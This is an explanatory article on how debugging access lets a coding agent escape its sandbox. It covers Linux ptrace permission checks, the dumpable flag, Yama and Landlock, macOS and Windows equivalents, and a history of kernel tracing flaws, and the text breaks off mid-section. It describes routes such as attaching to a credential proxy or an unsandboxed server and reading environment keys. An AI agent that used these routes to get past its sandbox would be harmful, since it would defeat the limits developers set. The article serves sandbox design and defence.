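# When debugging access lets a coding agent escape its sandbox

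## What a debugger can do and what a sandbox is meant to stop

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, is a language model that edits files and runs commands to do software work. Much of that work is debugging, which means finding out why a program crashes, hangs or gives a wrong answer. Programmers often do this with a debugger, a tool that attaches to another running program and shows what is in its memory. Many developers run their agents in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and processes a program can reach. Debuggers and sandboxes conflict because a debugger needs access to other programs, and on a developer's machine some of those programs hold passwords, keys or permissions that the developer did not want the agent to have.

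A sandbox escape happens when a program obtains information or causes an effect that its sandbox is meant to block, whether or not anyone intended it. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, lists three ways an agent can cause harm: a user directs it badly, the model does something nobody asked for, or an outsider attacks it through the files and tools it uses. A limit on what the agent can reach should hold in all three cases.

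### The processes around an agent

The model usually runs on its maker's servers, while the harness, the program that runs the model's commands and applies permissions, is on the developer's machine. The model can only request an action, such as running the test suite. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a survey of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group, points out that the harness has to prevent the damage if a request is dangerous.

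The harness does everything on the machine through processes. A process is a running program with its own memory, a number that identifies it (the process ID), and a number that records which account owns it (the user ID). The kernel, the core of the operating system, shares out memory and hardware and decides what each process may access. To open a file, start another process or send data over the network, a process has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

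In a typical session, the harness starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts the program under test. The harness may also start an MCP server, a helper program that offers an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. A network proxy may be running too, passing on connections to approved sites and refusing the rest. The developer's own programs, such as a browser or a remote login to a company server, run alongside these. Most of these processes share one user ID unless someone has arranged otherwise, because a new process inherits its parent's user ID, according to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the reference manual for Linux's programming interfaces.

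Products differ in what they sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in file tools or the proxy. Local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, run with the developer's full access. The sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, whereas Plaskett found in May 2026 that Cursor's desktop application on macOS sandboxed its agent by default.

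A developer can instead put the entire harness inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel and process table. This puts one boundary around everything, but the agent is then on the same side of it as any secrets the harness holds. Some helpers are also hard to move inside. For Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine, Anthropic moved local MCP servers back out to the host, partly because some of them need to connect to local processes such as databases.

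### How Linux draws the limits

Linux mostly uses user IDs to decide what a process may do. An ordinary process can generally act on its own user's files and processes, while the administrator, whose user ID is 0, traditionally bypasses the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, the kernel has divided that power into kernel capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. Two of those listed in the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* are directly relevant to debugging. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets its holder trace arbitrary processes and transfer data to or from their memory, and CAP_KILL lets its holder send signals without the usual permission check.

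A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of process numbers, users, files or network. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, and container software uses them to build containers. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a network namespace with no connection to the developer's network, so their traffic has to leave through the proxy. The process-number type matters more for debugging, because a debugger identifies its target by process number, and a process inside such a namespace ordinarily has no number for a process outside it.

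A seccomp filter is a set of rules that allows or blocks a process's system calls based on their numbers and arguments. A child process inherits its parent's filters. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for building one. It also warns that sandboxes built on these filters should not allow tracing, even of other sandboxed processes, without extreme care, because a tracer may be able to escape the sandbox.

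### What debugging access consists of

Debugging access is permission to inspect, change, pause or stop a running process. Linux provides most of it through one system call, ptrace, which lets one process (the tracer) observe and control another (the tracee). A debugger can start a program under its control, or it can attach to a process that is already running and become its tracer. Programmers use attaching to diagnose a server that is already misbehaving, but it can also let a coding agent debug processes it didn't start.

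A debugger's basic operation is to pause the program it is debugging. According to *ptrace(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the program (the "tracee") stops whenever a signal other than the kill signal arrives for it, and the debugger (the "tracer") can examine it while it is stopped. The tracer can also let it run for one instruction, or until it next enters or leaves a system call. Programmers use pauses to set breakpoints, places in the code where the program halts so that they can inspect it. They also use stops at system calls to log what a program requests from the kernel, which can show, for example, that it looked for its settings file in the wrong directory.

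While the tracee is stopped, the tracer can read and write its memory. A debugger reads memory to display the value of a variable, and a programmer might change one bad value to see whether the rest of the calculation then comes out right. The tracer can also read and change the registers, which are the processor's small working slots. One of them holds the address of the next instruction, so a programmer can read it to find where a hung program is stuck. A debugger can also change the registers to make the program run one of its own functions on demand, such as one that prints a complicated data structure in readable form.

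A programmer can inspect some parts of a process without pausing it. Linux gives each process a directory under /proc, with entries for its memory layout, open files and other details. One entry holds the environment the program started with, a list of named settings such as a database address. Programmers read it to check that a server received the right configuration. Developers also commonly pass API keys through the environment, so the entry may contain a secret. The kernel treats reading it as a form of process inspection and, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), applies a version of the check that governs ptrace.

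A process refers to each open file or network connection by a small number called a file descriptor. Since Linux 5.6, one process has been able to copy another's descriptor. The copy refers to the same open file or connection and works just as well as the original. The Linux manual page *pidfd_getfd(2)* notes that the owner doesn't need to cooperate, unlike in the older method, where it has to send the descriptor. A programmer debugging a stalled connection can use the copy to check the connection's state while the program keeps running. When the descriptors refer to a file, they share a position in it, so reading through the copy also moves the original's position.

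Signals are short notifications that can pause a process, resume it, ask it to exit, or kill it. An agent ordinarily sends one to end a test that has hung. Sending a signal does not require ptrace, and the kernel decides who may send one by a separate rule, also based on user IDs. An agent with no debugger installed may therefore still have this part of debugging access. Unlike an ordinary sender, a tracer can also withhold a signal on its way to the tracee or replace it with a different one.

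### Why control of a process carries its authority

The kernel handles a system call according to the user ID, capabilities, namespaces and filters of the process that makes it, regardless of whether the program's author or a tracer put the instruction there. A tracer that can rewrite memory and registers can therefore have the traced process make requests that the tracer could not make itself. If a sandboxed agent could attach to an MCP server running outside the sandbox, for example, it could read whatever the server has in memory and use the server's access to the developer's home directory and network.

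A process that can read from another process but not write to it can obtain information but cannot act through the target. The kernel's checks therefore have a "read" level and a stricter "attach" level. Read access can still be dangerous, because the information may be a password that works elsewhere. Taking over a process gives a tracer nothing new if the target has the same access as the tracer and no secrets of its own.

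### When debugging access amounts to escape

Debugging access amounts to sandbox escape when the agent can inspect, alter or stop a process that holds something the sandbox denies to the agent. That may be a secret, a permission, an open connection or a job, such as enforcing one of the sandbox's limits.

A test program that the agent starts from its own sandboxed shell has the agent's user ID and, as the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes, a copy of its parent's environment. It runs under the same filters and the same limits on files and network. The agent could already do anything the program can do, so reading its memory or killing it doesn't escape the sandbox. This is also the debugging that agents most often need. But the result depends on how the program started. Claude Code lets developers list commands that run outside the sandbox, and a test server launched by one of those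 has the developer's full access. Attaching to that server from inside the sandbox would be an escape, even if it is the same program with the same bug. Setuid programs are another exception, since they run with their owner's permissions, often the administrator's, no matter who starts them.

Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely recommends keeping an API key in a proxy outside the agent's boundary. The proxy adds the key to outgoing requests, so the agent can call the service but "never sees the credential itself". Claude Code offers a version of this in which sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key on requests to permitted sites. If the agent could read the proxy's memory, that would plainly be an escape, because it could use the key for requests the proxy would have refused or pass the key to someone else. Altering the proxy would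 plainly be an escape too, because the agent might change which sites are permitted.

Stopping the proxy is less clearly an escape. In Claude Code's Linux design, sandboxed commands would then have no network, so the agent would only lose access. Any other program that relied on the proxy would also fail, and whether that makes it an escape depends on whether the sandbox was supposed to protect that program.

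To apply the test, we have to know what the sandbox denies, which is sometimes surprising. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer's files, including files that contain credentials. If an agent extracted a key from a process's memory when the same key was in a readable file, it would gain nothing the sandbox withheld. OpenAI gives the agent's environment a restricted key that can only connect environments, and tells developers in its documentation that code the agent writes can read it. Developers' application keys and third-party credentials belong outside the environment, where a broker adds them to approved requests. An agent would therefore escape the sandbox by obtaining one of those credentials, but not by reading the restricted key.

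An agent can gain forbidden access in two ways. In one, the kernel works as designed, but its rules are looser than the sandbox's owner supposed. Linux's traditional rules let a process examine the memory of the same user's other processes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama*, which describes a security module that narrows those rules, gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or remote login sessions and extracts credentials from them. The remedy in such cases is a stricter setting or a better-placed boundary.

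In the other case, a flaw in the kernel allows access that the rules forbid. Ordinary sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, so no setting inside them can be relied on to protect against every such flaw. The remedy is a patch, and until one arrives a separate kernel helps. Docker's *Isolation layers*, for instance, describes a product that gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel and no access to the host's processes. That protection still depends on the security of the software that simulates the virtual machine's hardware.

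An administrator may not be able to tell from a log entry showing a successful attach whether to change a setting or install an update. When the flaw is in the kernel's tracing check, the agent makes an ordinary request to attach and the kernel wrongly grants it, so the entry can look the same as if a setting had allowed the attach.

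## How the operating system decides who may inspect a process

Linux decides who may inspect a process by running a series of tests on the process making the request (the caller) and the process to be inspected (the target). The ptrace manual in the Linux man-pages lists the tests in order. The first can grant access outright, but the later tests can only refuse it, so a request from one process to inspect another must pass all of those.

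### The steps of the check

The kernel first checks whether the caller and the target belong to the same process. If they do, it allows access immediately, because the threads of a process (the tasks it runs in parallel) already share the same memory.

Linux then compares the caller's user and group IDs with the target's. Each process has several user IDs. The real ID normally identifies the account that started the process, the effective ID governs most of its permissions, and the saved ID is one that the process can switch back to. In an ordinary program all three are the same. The caller's user ID has to match all three of the target's user IDs, and its group ID has to match all three of the target's group IDs. When a developer starts a setuid program, the process has the developer's real ID but the program owner's effective ID, so the developer's shell fails this test and can't attach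 to it.

The caller also has several IDs, and the kernel chooses which one to check based on the type of request. For ptrace calls, it uses the real ID, for historical reasons according to the manual. For files under /proc, it generally uses the filesystem ID, which is almost always the same as the effective ID. These IDs are normally identical in an agent's shell, so the choice matters only for callers that run with someone else's permissions.

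A caller whose IDs don't match the target's can still pass the check if it has CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the kernel capability for tracing, in the target's user namespace. Each user namespace has its own user IDs and capabilities, so a process can be the administrator inside one and an ordinary user outside it. An agent that is the administrator only in its sandbox's namespace may be able to trace any process there, but that role gives it no additional access to the developer's processes outside.

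The kernel next checks the target's dumpable flag. If the flag is anything other than 1, the kernel refuses access unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace.

Finally, the kernel consults its security modules, which add their own rules. Most of these modules are optional, including SELinux, Yama and Landlock, but commoncap always runs and compares the capabilities of the two processes. The caller passes if it is in the same user namespace as the target and has every capability that the target is permitted to use. Otherwise it needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace. This test matters for programs that run under the developer's own user ID but with some of the administrator's privileges. For example, an administrator may have given a network capture tool the capability to read raw traffic, which the developer's shell doesn't have.

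The commoncap test also helps sandboxes. Suppose an agent's shell runs in its own user namespace under the developer's user ID. Its IDs match those of the developer's other programs, but those programs run in the outer namespace, where the shell has no capabilities, so the kernel does not let the shell inspect any process there.

A process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE passes the ID test, the dumpable test and the commoncap check. If an administrator gives an agent this capability in the same user namespace as the developer's programs, perhaps because a debugger wouldn't attach without it, only the optional security modules can still stop the agent from inspecting those programs.

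A debugger also can't attach to a process that another debugger is already tracing, because a process can have only one tracer at a time.

### What the dumpable flag protects

The dumpable flag determines whether the kernel may write a core dump, a file holding the process's memory and state, when the process crashes. Linux also uses the flag to control whether another process may read that memory directly, since either would expose a password held there.

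A process's dumpable flag is normally 1. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026), the kernel resets the flag to a system-wide value, 0 by default, when the process changes its effective or filesystem user or group ID. The kernel also resets the flag when the process starts a setuid program that changes the process's effective ID, or a program whose file grants capabilities the process didn't already have.

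The kernel needs this flag as well as the user ID comparison because a process can switch accounts and keep what it obtained under the old one. For example, a service might start as the administrator, read a private key and then switch permanently to the developer's account. All three of its user IDs would then match those of the developer's shell, so the ID comparison alone would let the shell inspect the service. The service would still have the key in memory, and it might have files open that the developer can't open. The kernel still refuses access because the switch reset the flag. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) describes a flaw that let callers past this check while the target was shutting down.

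A process can also clear its own flag. According to the Linux kernel documentation, ssh-agent, which holds a user's keys for remote logins, does this, but many programs with secrets don't. A request to clear the flag affects only the process that makes it, so a developer who wants a non-dumpable proxy needs one that clears the flag in its own code.

Clearing the dumpable flag makes the proxy harder to maintain. The proxy will leave no core dump if it crashes, and the developer's debugger can't attach to it without CAP_SYS_PTRACE. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a small program that exists to hold credentials. It would be a much worse one for the application under development, which the developer and the agent both need to debug.

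### Other interfaces that use the same check

The kernel runs this check for many requests besides ptrace, at either the read level or the stricter attach level. Despite the names, reading a process's memory requires the attach level.

The process_vm_readv system call copies data out of another process's memory without attaching to it, but the caller must still pass the attach-level check, according to Ubuntu's manual page. The matching call for writing has the same condition. The Linux man-pages also list this check for accessing a process's memory through the file in its /proc directory (*proc_pid_mem(5)*) and for copying another process's open files and connections with pidfd_getfd.

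A sandbox that blocks only the ptrace system call would therefore leave open several other routes to a process's memory and files, and removing the debugger from the machine would not close them. A rule inside the check that these routes share covers all of them, which is a good reason to restrict debugging there rather than tool by tool.

The read level covers requests that Linux treats as less dangerous, such as reading the environment a program started with, finding out which namespaces it belongs to, or testing whether two processes share an open file or other resource. In a few cases, when a check fails, the kernel returns the file with the sensitive fields blanked out instead of returning an error. It makes no audit record in these cases, because reading such a file isn't a violation.

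For a coding agent, the environment matters most because it may contain API keys. A server that reads its key and then deletes the variable can still expose the key in `/proc/[pid]/environ`. According to the Linux man-pages, that file doesn't reflect changes a program makes through the usual library functions.

### Yama's four levels

Yama tightens the kernel's basic rules through a machine-wide setting called ptrace_scope, which has four levels. The setting has been available since Linux 3.4 on kernels that include Yama.

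At level 0, Yama adds no restriction, so debuggers and crash reporters work as they did before Yama existed. A process can attach to any other process of the same user if the target is dumpable and passes the other tests.

At level 1, a process can attach only to its descendants, the processes it started directly or indirectly. A process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace is exempt from this limit. A developer or agent can still start a program under a debugger, because the new program requests tracing by its parent, which Yama does not restrict at this level. But an ordinary user can no longer attach a debugger to most programs that are already running.

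The descendant rule can prevent a debugger from attaching to a process that the same agent started. If an agent's shell starts a test server and later a debugger, the debugger can't attach to the server because both are children of the shell. The rule would allow the shell itself to attach, but a shell has no debugging functions. Yama checks descent by following each process's current parent, and Linux assigns a new parent to a process when its original parent exits. If a harness uses a fresh shell for every command, a server left over from an earlier command will not be a descendant of the current shell.

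A target can make an exception for one other process by giving the kernel that process's number. Yama then lets the chosen process and its descendants attach as if they were the target's ancestors. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PTRACER(2const)* (2024), each new exception replaces the last, and the target can also cancel it. Chromium, Firefox and the KDE desktop rely on the exception for their crash handlers, which are separate programs that inspect a failed program and save a report. They need it because a crash handler usually isn't an ancestor of the program it inspects. Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, uses the exception to let its own processes trace each other.

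A process can also declare that anyone may trace it. This turns off Yama's limit for that process, but the rest of the check still applies, so the caller still needs matching user IDs. If a developer's application does this to make debugging easier, an agent running under the same account may be able to attach to it at level 1.

At level 2, only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace can attach. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026) recommends this level for most production machines as a temporary defense against CVE-2026-46333, but warns that ordinary users will no longer be able to attach debuggers to their own processes. They also can't start a new program under a debugger, because Cook's *yama_lsm.c*, the module's source code, requires the same capability when a program requests tracing by its parent.

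Crash reporters can break at level 2 because the exception for a chosen tracer has no effect there. Qualys warns that browsers' crash reporters may be affected, though it expects Firefox and Chromium to handle the restriction. It says level 2 may also break some container debugging features and CRIU, a tool that saves a running program so that it can resume later.

At level 3, nobody, including the administrator, can attach to a process or start one under a debugger. Red Hat warns that debuggers, monitoring tools and anything else that depends on ptrace will stop working. Level 3 could suit a server where nobody debugs, but it makes little sense on a developer's machine.

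The ptrace manual lists level 1 as the default, but the copy of Cook's code in Debian's package of Linux 6.17 starts at level 0 and prints a startup message that Yama is disabled by default. A developer who relies on level 1 to keep an agent away from a password manager should check the value on their system.

Cook's code checks ptrace_scope only when a request needs attach permission, so none of these levels restricts requests that need only read permission. At level 1, 2 or even 3, an agent can still read the starting environment of the user's other dumpable processes unless some other limit prevents it. Raising ptrace_scope therefore protects API keys in memory but not the copies in the environment files.

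User namespaces also weaken Yama. A process outside a user namespace has every capability over the processes inside it if it is in the parent namespace and has the same effective user ID as the namespace's creator. According to the manual, this effectively removes Yama's protection at levels 1 and 2. If a developer isolates the proxy in a user namespace and leaves the agent outside under the same account, the agent has CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the proxy. Under the manual's rules, that capability also overrides the proxy's dumpable flag. The agent gains nothing from the namespace rule if it is inside and the proxy is outside.

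When Yama refuses an attach, it normally writes a line to the kernel log with the names and process IDs of both processes, though it limits how often it does this. It logs nothing when it allows an attach.

### Which levels can be lowered without a reboot

Qualys recommended that administrators who couldn't install the fixed kernel yet set ptrace_scope to 2, and listed as one drawback that the setting can't be lowered again without a reboot. A reader commented that on Ubuntu Noble it could be lowered from 2 to 1, but not from 3.

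In the kernel documentation, only level 3 of ptrace_scope carries the warning that the value "cannot be changed", and Cook's code works the same way. An administrator can write any value from 0 to 3 unless the current value is 3, in which case the code accepts only another 3. Canonical's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* tells Ubuntu users to set ptrace_scope back to 1 after installing the new kernel, with no reboot for that step, and advises against setting it to 0. Red Hat also warns of a reboot only for level 3, although its instructions for undoing the change give one procedure for both levels and omit the reboot.

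A developer can therefore keep a machine at level 2 and lower it to 1 for a debugging session. Changing the level requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE, so an ordinary agent can't do it on its own. An agent running as the machine's administrator could, but level 2 wouldn't stop it from attaching to other processes anyway.

### Landlock's rule for sandboxed processes

Landlock is a security module that lets a process restrict itself, even without special privileges. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process can give up access to chosen files, network ports and other resources, and that the limits also bind every process it starts afterwards. The process can add limits later but never remove any. A process under such limits belongs to a Landlock domain, and adding limits creates a new domain nested inside the old one.

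A sandboxed process may trace another only if the target is in the same domain or in one nested inside it. The target then has at least the same Landlock limits as the tracer, so taking it over can't give the tracer access that Landlock denies it. If a harness puts the agent's shell in a domain before running any commands, test programs started from the shell inherit the domain, and the agent can debug them. It can't debug the proxy or the editor, which run outside the domain.

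This rule applies automatically, whatever else the sandbox restricts. The Linux kernel's *Landlock* source code shows that the rule covers both levels of the check, so a sandboxed shell cannot read the environment of a process outside the sandbox. Yama does not prevent this. The Landlock code also makes no exception for processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

Landlock decides whether one process can trace another by comparing their positions in the domain hierarchy, not their restrictions. Processes in two sandboxes that a harness starts side by side therefore can't trace each other, even if the sandboxes have the same settings. If the harness creates a new domain for each command, a debugger started by the second command can't attach to a server started by the first. Using one domain for the whole session avoids this problem.

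The rule restricts only tracers that are in a domain. A program that the developer runs outside any sandbox can still trace the agent's processes if the rest of the check allows it. Landlock handles signals separately, through an option that a sandbox has to turn on.

The newest version of Landlock's interface can also limit which kernel capabilities a process may use. A process that creates a user namespace receives every capability inside that namespace, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which Landlock can now withhold.

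All of this requires a kernel that supports Landlock. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection is available, and his sample code runs without a sandbox if the kernel offers none. That is sensible for an application that uses Landlock as extra protection, but a harness that relies on it to keep an agent away from its proxy should probably refuse to start.

### An example with four processes

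The table shows whether an agent's shell could attach to each of three other processes, and whether it could read the environment that each one started with. The three are a test program that the shell started, a network proxy that the harness started, and the developer's editor. All four processes run under one user ID in the same user namespace. None has extra capabilities or has declared a chosen tracer, and no Landlock domain or other sandbox limit applies.

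| Target | Attach at ptrace_scope 0 | Attach at ptrace_scope 1 | Attach at ptrace_scope 2 | Read starting environment (any level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proxy, dumpable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Proxy, non-dumpable | No | No | No | No |
| Developer's editor | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The editor's row stays the same if the developer launched the agent from a terminal inside the editor. The editor is then an ancestor of the shell and may attach to it at level 1, but this doesn't let the shell attach to the editor.

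Raising `ptrace_scope` from 0 to 1 protects the memory of the proxy and the editor while still letting the agent debug processes it starts. Raising it to 2 prevents the agent from debugging those processes and gives the proxy and editor no further protection. Clearing the dumpable flag protects the proxy better than any level of `ptrace_scope` because it also protects the proxy's environment variables. The developer can't do the same for an editor that doesn't support it.

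If the shell had CAP_SYS_PTRACE in this user namespace, every answer in the table would be yes, even for the non-dumpable proxy. Only level 3 would then prevent the shell from attaching.

If the harness instead put the shell in a Landlock domain before the shell started the test program, the shell could attach to the test program at levels 0 and 1 but could not inspect any other process in the table. At level 0, a debugger started from the shell could also attach to the test program, since both would be in the same domain. However, level 0 would again let the developer's unsandboxed programs attach to each other.

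### The equivalent controls on macOS and Windows

On macOS, a program controls another process through that process's task port. A task is the kernel's record of a process's memory and threads, and a task port is a handle to that task. A program that obtains the control port for a task can read and write the process's memory and change its registers, much as a tracer can on Linux.

On macOS, matching user IDs are often not enough to obtain a process's task port. The system also checks entitlements, which are permissions embedded in a program's code signature. A debugger can carry an entitlement that marks it as a debugging tool, and a program can carry another, get-task-allow, that lets debuggers obtain its task port. Apple's development tools normally add get-task-allow to test builds, and developers remove it before release. Most released software uses the hardened runtime, a set of protections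 against tampering. When macOS's standard system protection is on, even the administrator ordinarily can't obtain the task port of a hardened program that lacks get-task-allow.

This suits coding agents fairly well, because an agent can debug the application it is building but not the developer's browser. The remaining risk is any helper that a developer compiled locally and either left with its debugging entitlement or never hardened.

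A macOS process can also use a ptrace request to deny later attempts to attach. This is the closest counterpart to clearing the dumpable flag on Linux, though it was designed to block debuggers and is unrelated to core dumps.

On Windows, a process has to open a handle to another process before acting on it, and the request must list the access rights it needs. Reading memory, writing memory, creating a thread, copying handles and terminating the process each have a separate right. Windows compares the request with the target's security descriptor, which lists the accounts that may have each right. It also compares integrity levels, which rank processes by trust. By default, a process at a lower level can't read or write the memory of one at a higher level. Windows has no general rule about whether a process may inspect its ancestors or descendants.

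On Windows, programs that run under the same account at the same integrity level can normally open each other's processes with full access. An agent's shell therefore has much the same access as it would on Linux with ptrace_scope set to 0, unless its sandbox uses a different account, a lower integrity level or some other restriction.

The debug privilege is the Windows counterpart of CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Administrators have it by default, but a process must enable it before using it. The process can then open almost any other process, regardless of the target's security descriptor. It still can't get full access to protected processes, which Windows reserves for specially signed software such as antivirus services and parts of the system.

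## Flaws in the tracing checks and how they were fixed

The rules in the previous section protect a process only if the kernel applies them correctly. Researchers have found errors in Linux's tracing checks since at least 2001. Most of the errors in the table let an ordinary user become the machine's administrator, and one let a program get around a sandbox. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of security problems.

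| Flaw | Linux versions affected | Repair | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2001-0317 | 2.2.18 and earlier | 2.2.19 (March 2001) | Administrator access |
| CVE-2003-0127 | 2.2 and 2.4 | 2.2.25 and 2.4.21 (2003) | Administrator access |
| Order of seccomp and ptrace | Before 4.8 | 4.8 (2016) | System calls that a sandbox's filter forbids |
| CVE-2019-13272 | Late 2016 to July 2019 | 5.1.17 | Administrator access |
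| CVE-2026-46333 | November 2016 to May 2026 | 7.0.8 and updates to older series | Administrator access, or secrets from protected files |
| CVE-2026-64371 | 2009 to 2026 | Patch of May 2026 | Details of a privileged process |

### 2001: a program gained privileges while a tracer was attaching

The kernel must not let an ordinary user trace a process that has gained the administrator's permissions by starting a setuid program. Linux 2.2 checked for this, but the check and the change of permissions were separate steps. A tracer that attached between the two steps gained control of a program running as the administrator. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

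CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in *Linux kernel contains race condition via ptrace/procfs/execve* (2001) that any local user could exploit the flaw in every Linux product built on kernel 2.2.18 or earlier. The flaw was older than the 2.2 series, since the security developer Solar Designer had also tried to fix it in 2.0. Progeny (2001), a Linux distributor, told customers that 2.4.0 and later were safe.

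Solar Designer (2001) explained in *Re: ptrace/execve race condition exploit* that his first patch only shortened the period in which an attacker could attach. Another researcher, Rafal Wojtczuk, noticed almost immediately and told him privately. Solar Designer then submitted a correct fix for 2.2.19 and waited for its release, because publishing another patch would have drawn attention to the flaw. According to CERT/CC, Red Hat's first update also failed to fix it.

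The *Linux 2.2.19 release notes* (Cox, 2001) listed the fix among a dozen other security updates. Wojciech Purczynski, who had discovered the flaw, published a working exploit on 27 March, just after the new kernel came out but before distributors had updates ready. Progeny, which announced its update in April, knew of no workaround, so its customers had to install a new kernel and restart.

### 2003: the kernel's own helper briefly belonged to the user

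Linux can load parts of itself, called modules, when a program needs them. In the 2.2 and 2.4 kernels, when a program requested a module that wasn't loaded, the kernel started a helper process. The helper started with the program's user ID and then switched to the administrator's. The design assumed that the helper belonged to the kernel and that users couldn't interfere with it, but until the switch, the tracing check treated it like any other process belonging to the user.

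Szombierski, who discovered the flaw, wrote in *linux kmod/ptrace bug* (2003) that most standard distributions were exposed because they had automatic module loading switched on. Solar Designer had never built that feature into his own distribution's kernels, and he advised others to avoid it for reliability as well as security (*Linux 2.2.25-ow1*, 2003). A year later, CERT/CC reported in *ptrace contains vulnerability allowing for local root compromise* (2004) that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

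*Ptrace hole / Linux 2.2.25* (Cox, 2003) announced a 2.2 kernel release that contained only this correction. Users of 2.4 got a patch first and had to wait until 2.4.21 for a release that included the fix. Before the 2.4 patch, the kernel stored the dumpable flag only with a process's memory. Cox's patch added a second flag to the process itself, and an ordinary tracer could trace the process only if both flags were set. The kernel cleared the second flag while starting a helper, so the helper was untraceable from its first moment. It also refused to start a helper from a process that was already being traced.

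Developers of the experimental 2.5 series had already rewritten the code that starts the helper so that the kernel started the module loader from one of its own processes. The loader therefore never had an ordinary user's ID. This design seems better because it leaves no period of vulnerability that a flag would have to protect.

### Before Linux 4.8: a tracer could change a call that the filter had approved

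When a process makes a system call, a seccomp filter can check it and a tracer can replace it with a different one. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel ran the filter before the tracer, so it could carry out a call that the filter had never checked. Anyone who wrote a filter but left ptrace available was assuming that the kernel would run the call the filter had approved.

Cook (2016), in *[PATCH 00/14] run seccomp after ptrace*, described the problem as long-standing and documented. He wrote that it mattered for containers and other filtered environments that needed ptrace, because "it allows for an escape of the seccomp filter". Sandboxes that blocked ptrace altogether weren't exposed, but nobody could use a debugger inside them. Cook's earlier patch, *[PATCH] seccomp* (2016), noted that blocking ptrace was the standard advice, and Docker's default filter followed it on older kernels.

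On a kernel older than 4.8, this flaw could have let a coding agent use a test program it was debugging to make system calls that their shared filter denied, without reaching any process outside the sandbox. This undermines the argument that letting an agent debug its own test programs should give it nothing new because they normally have the same filter as its shell.

In May 2016, Cook proposed running the filter a second time after the tracer had finished. In June he replaced that with a simpler design in which the tracer runs first and the filter checks the resulting call. He also closed a related gap by making the kernel run the filter again after a tracer replies to a decision the filter handed to it. His Linux Security Summit slides, *seccomp update* (2016), list Linux 4.8 as the version with the new order.

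One objection to the new order was that the kernel's tracing code would now run before the filter could reject a call, which might expose that code to more attacks. Cook answered that a process could already reach the tracing code through any call the filter allowed. The change also made filters easier to debug, since a tracer now sees a forbidden call before the filter acts on it. A minor drawback is that if a tracer cancels a call, the kernel no longer passes it to the audit log.

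### 2019: the kernel recorded the wrong process's credentials

When tracing begins, Linux records credentials for the tracing relationship. If the tracee later starts a setuid program, the kernel uses these credentials to decide whether the tracer may keep control. Usually the tracer requests the tracing, so its credentials are the right ones to record. But a process can also request tracing by its parent, and in that case the kernel still recorded the parent's credentials, as if the parent had made the request.

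An unprivileged process with a privileged parent could therefore create a tracing relationship that the kernel marked as privileged. The mark remained even if the parent later gave up its privileges and started a program that an attacker controlled. Kroah-Hartman (2019), in *[PATCH 4.14 23/56] ptrace*, circulated a fix for an older kernel series. In it, Jann Horn of Google changed the rule so that the kernel always records the credentials of the process making the request. The patch replaced three lines of code with one and corrected a memory-handling error in the same code that could crash the machine.

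The flaw dated from late 2016, when a developer replaced a yes-or-no mark on the relationship with a copy of the tracer's credentials. This was more precise, but it recorded the wrong process's credentials whenever a child made the request.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-13272* (2019) lists Linux 5.1.17 as the first fixed version, and Ubuntu also shipped the fix in its own versions of older kernels. The same entry says an SELinux setting that denies ptrace might work as a temporary defense in some environments. According to GCVE's *CVE-2019-13272* (2019), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as known to have been exploited.

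### 2026: the kernel skipped the dumpable test for a dying process

CVE-2026-46333 concerns a process that is shutting down. The kernel releases the process's memory before it closes the process's files. The dumpable flag is stored with the memory, so once the memory was gone, the tracing check had no flag to read and treated the process as dumpable.

The user ID comparison still applied, but it didn't protect a privileged process that had switched to the user's account before exiting. Only the dumpable flag protects such a process, and without it an ordinary user could copy and use the process's open files and connections.

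Qualys, the security firm that reported the flaw, tested it on default installations of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora. Its researchers wrote four exploits, each for a different privileged program. One obtained the file of password hashes, another obtained the private keys that identify a machine to remote users, and the other two ran commands as the administrator. Not every exploit worked on every distribution. Qualys chose the four programs from its earlier research and did not search exhaustively, so other programs may also be exposed.

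An attacker needed a local account or control of a program running under one. Qualys's examples were a phished developer's account and a CI runner (a machine that automatically builds and tests code). A coding agent with an unsandboxed shell already has this access.

#### How the flaw got in

The mistake came from a fix for a different security problem. A process could move into a user namespace after it started, and that namespace's administrator might then gain the right to trace it. Eric Biederman, the kernel developer who wrote the 2016 change, had the kernel record which user namespace a process was in when it started its current program. A tracer relying on CAP_SYS_PTRACE would then need that capability in the recorded namespace. He stored the record with the process's memory, next to the dumpable flag.

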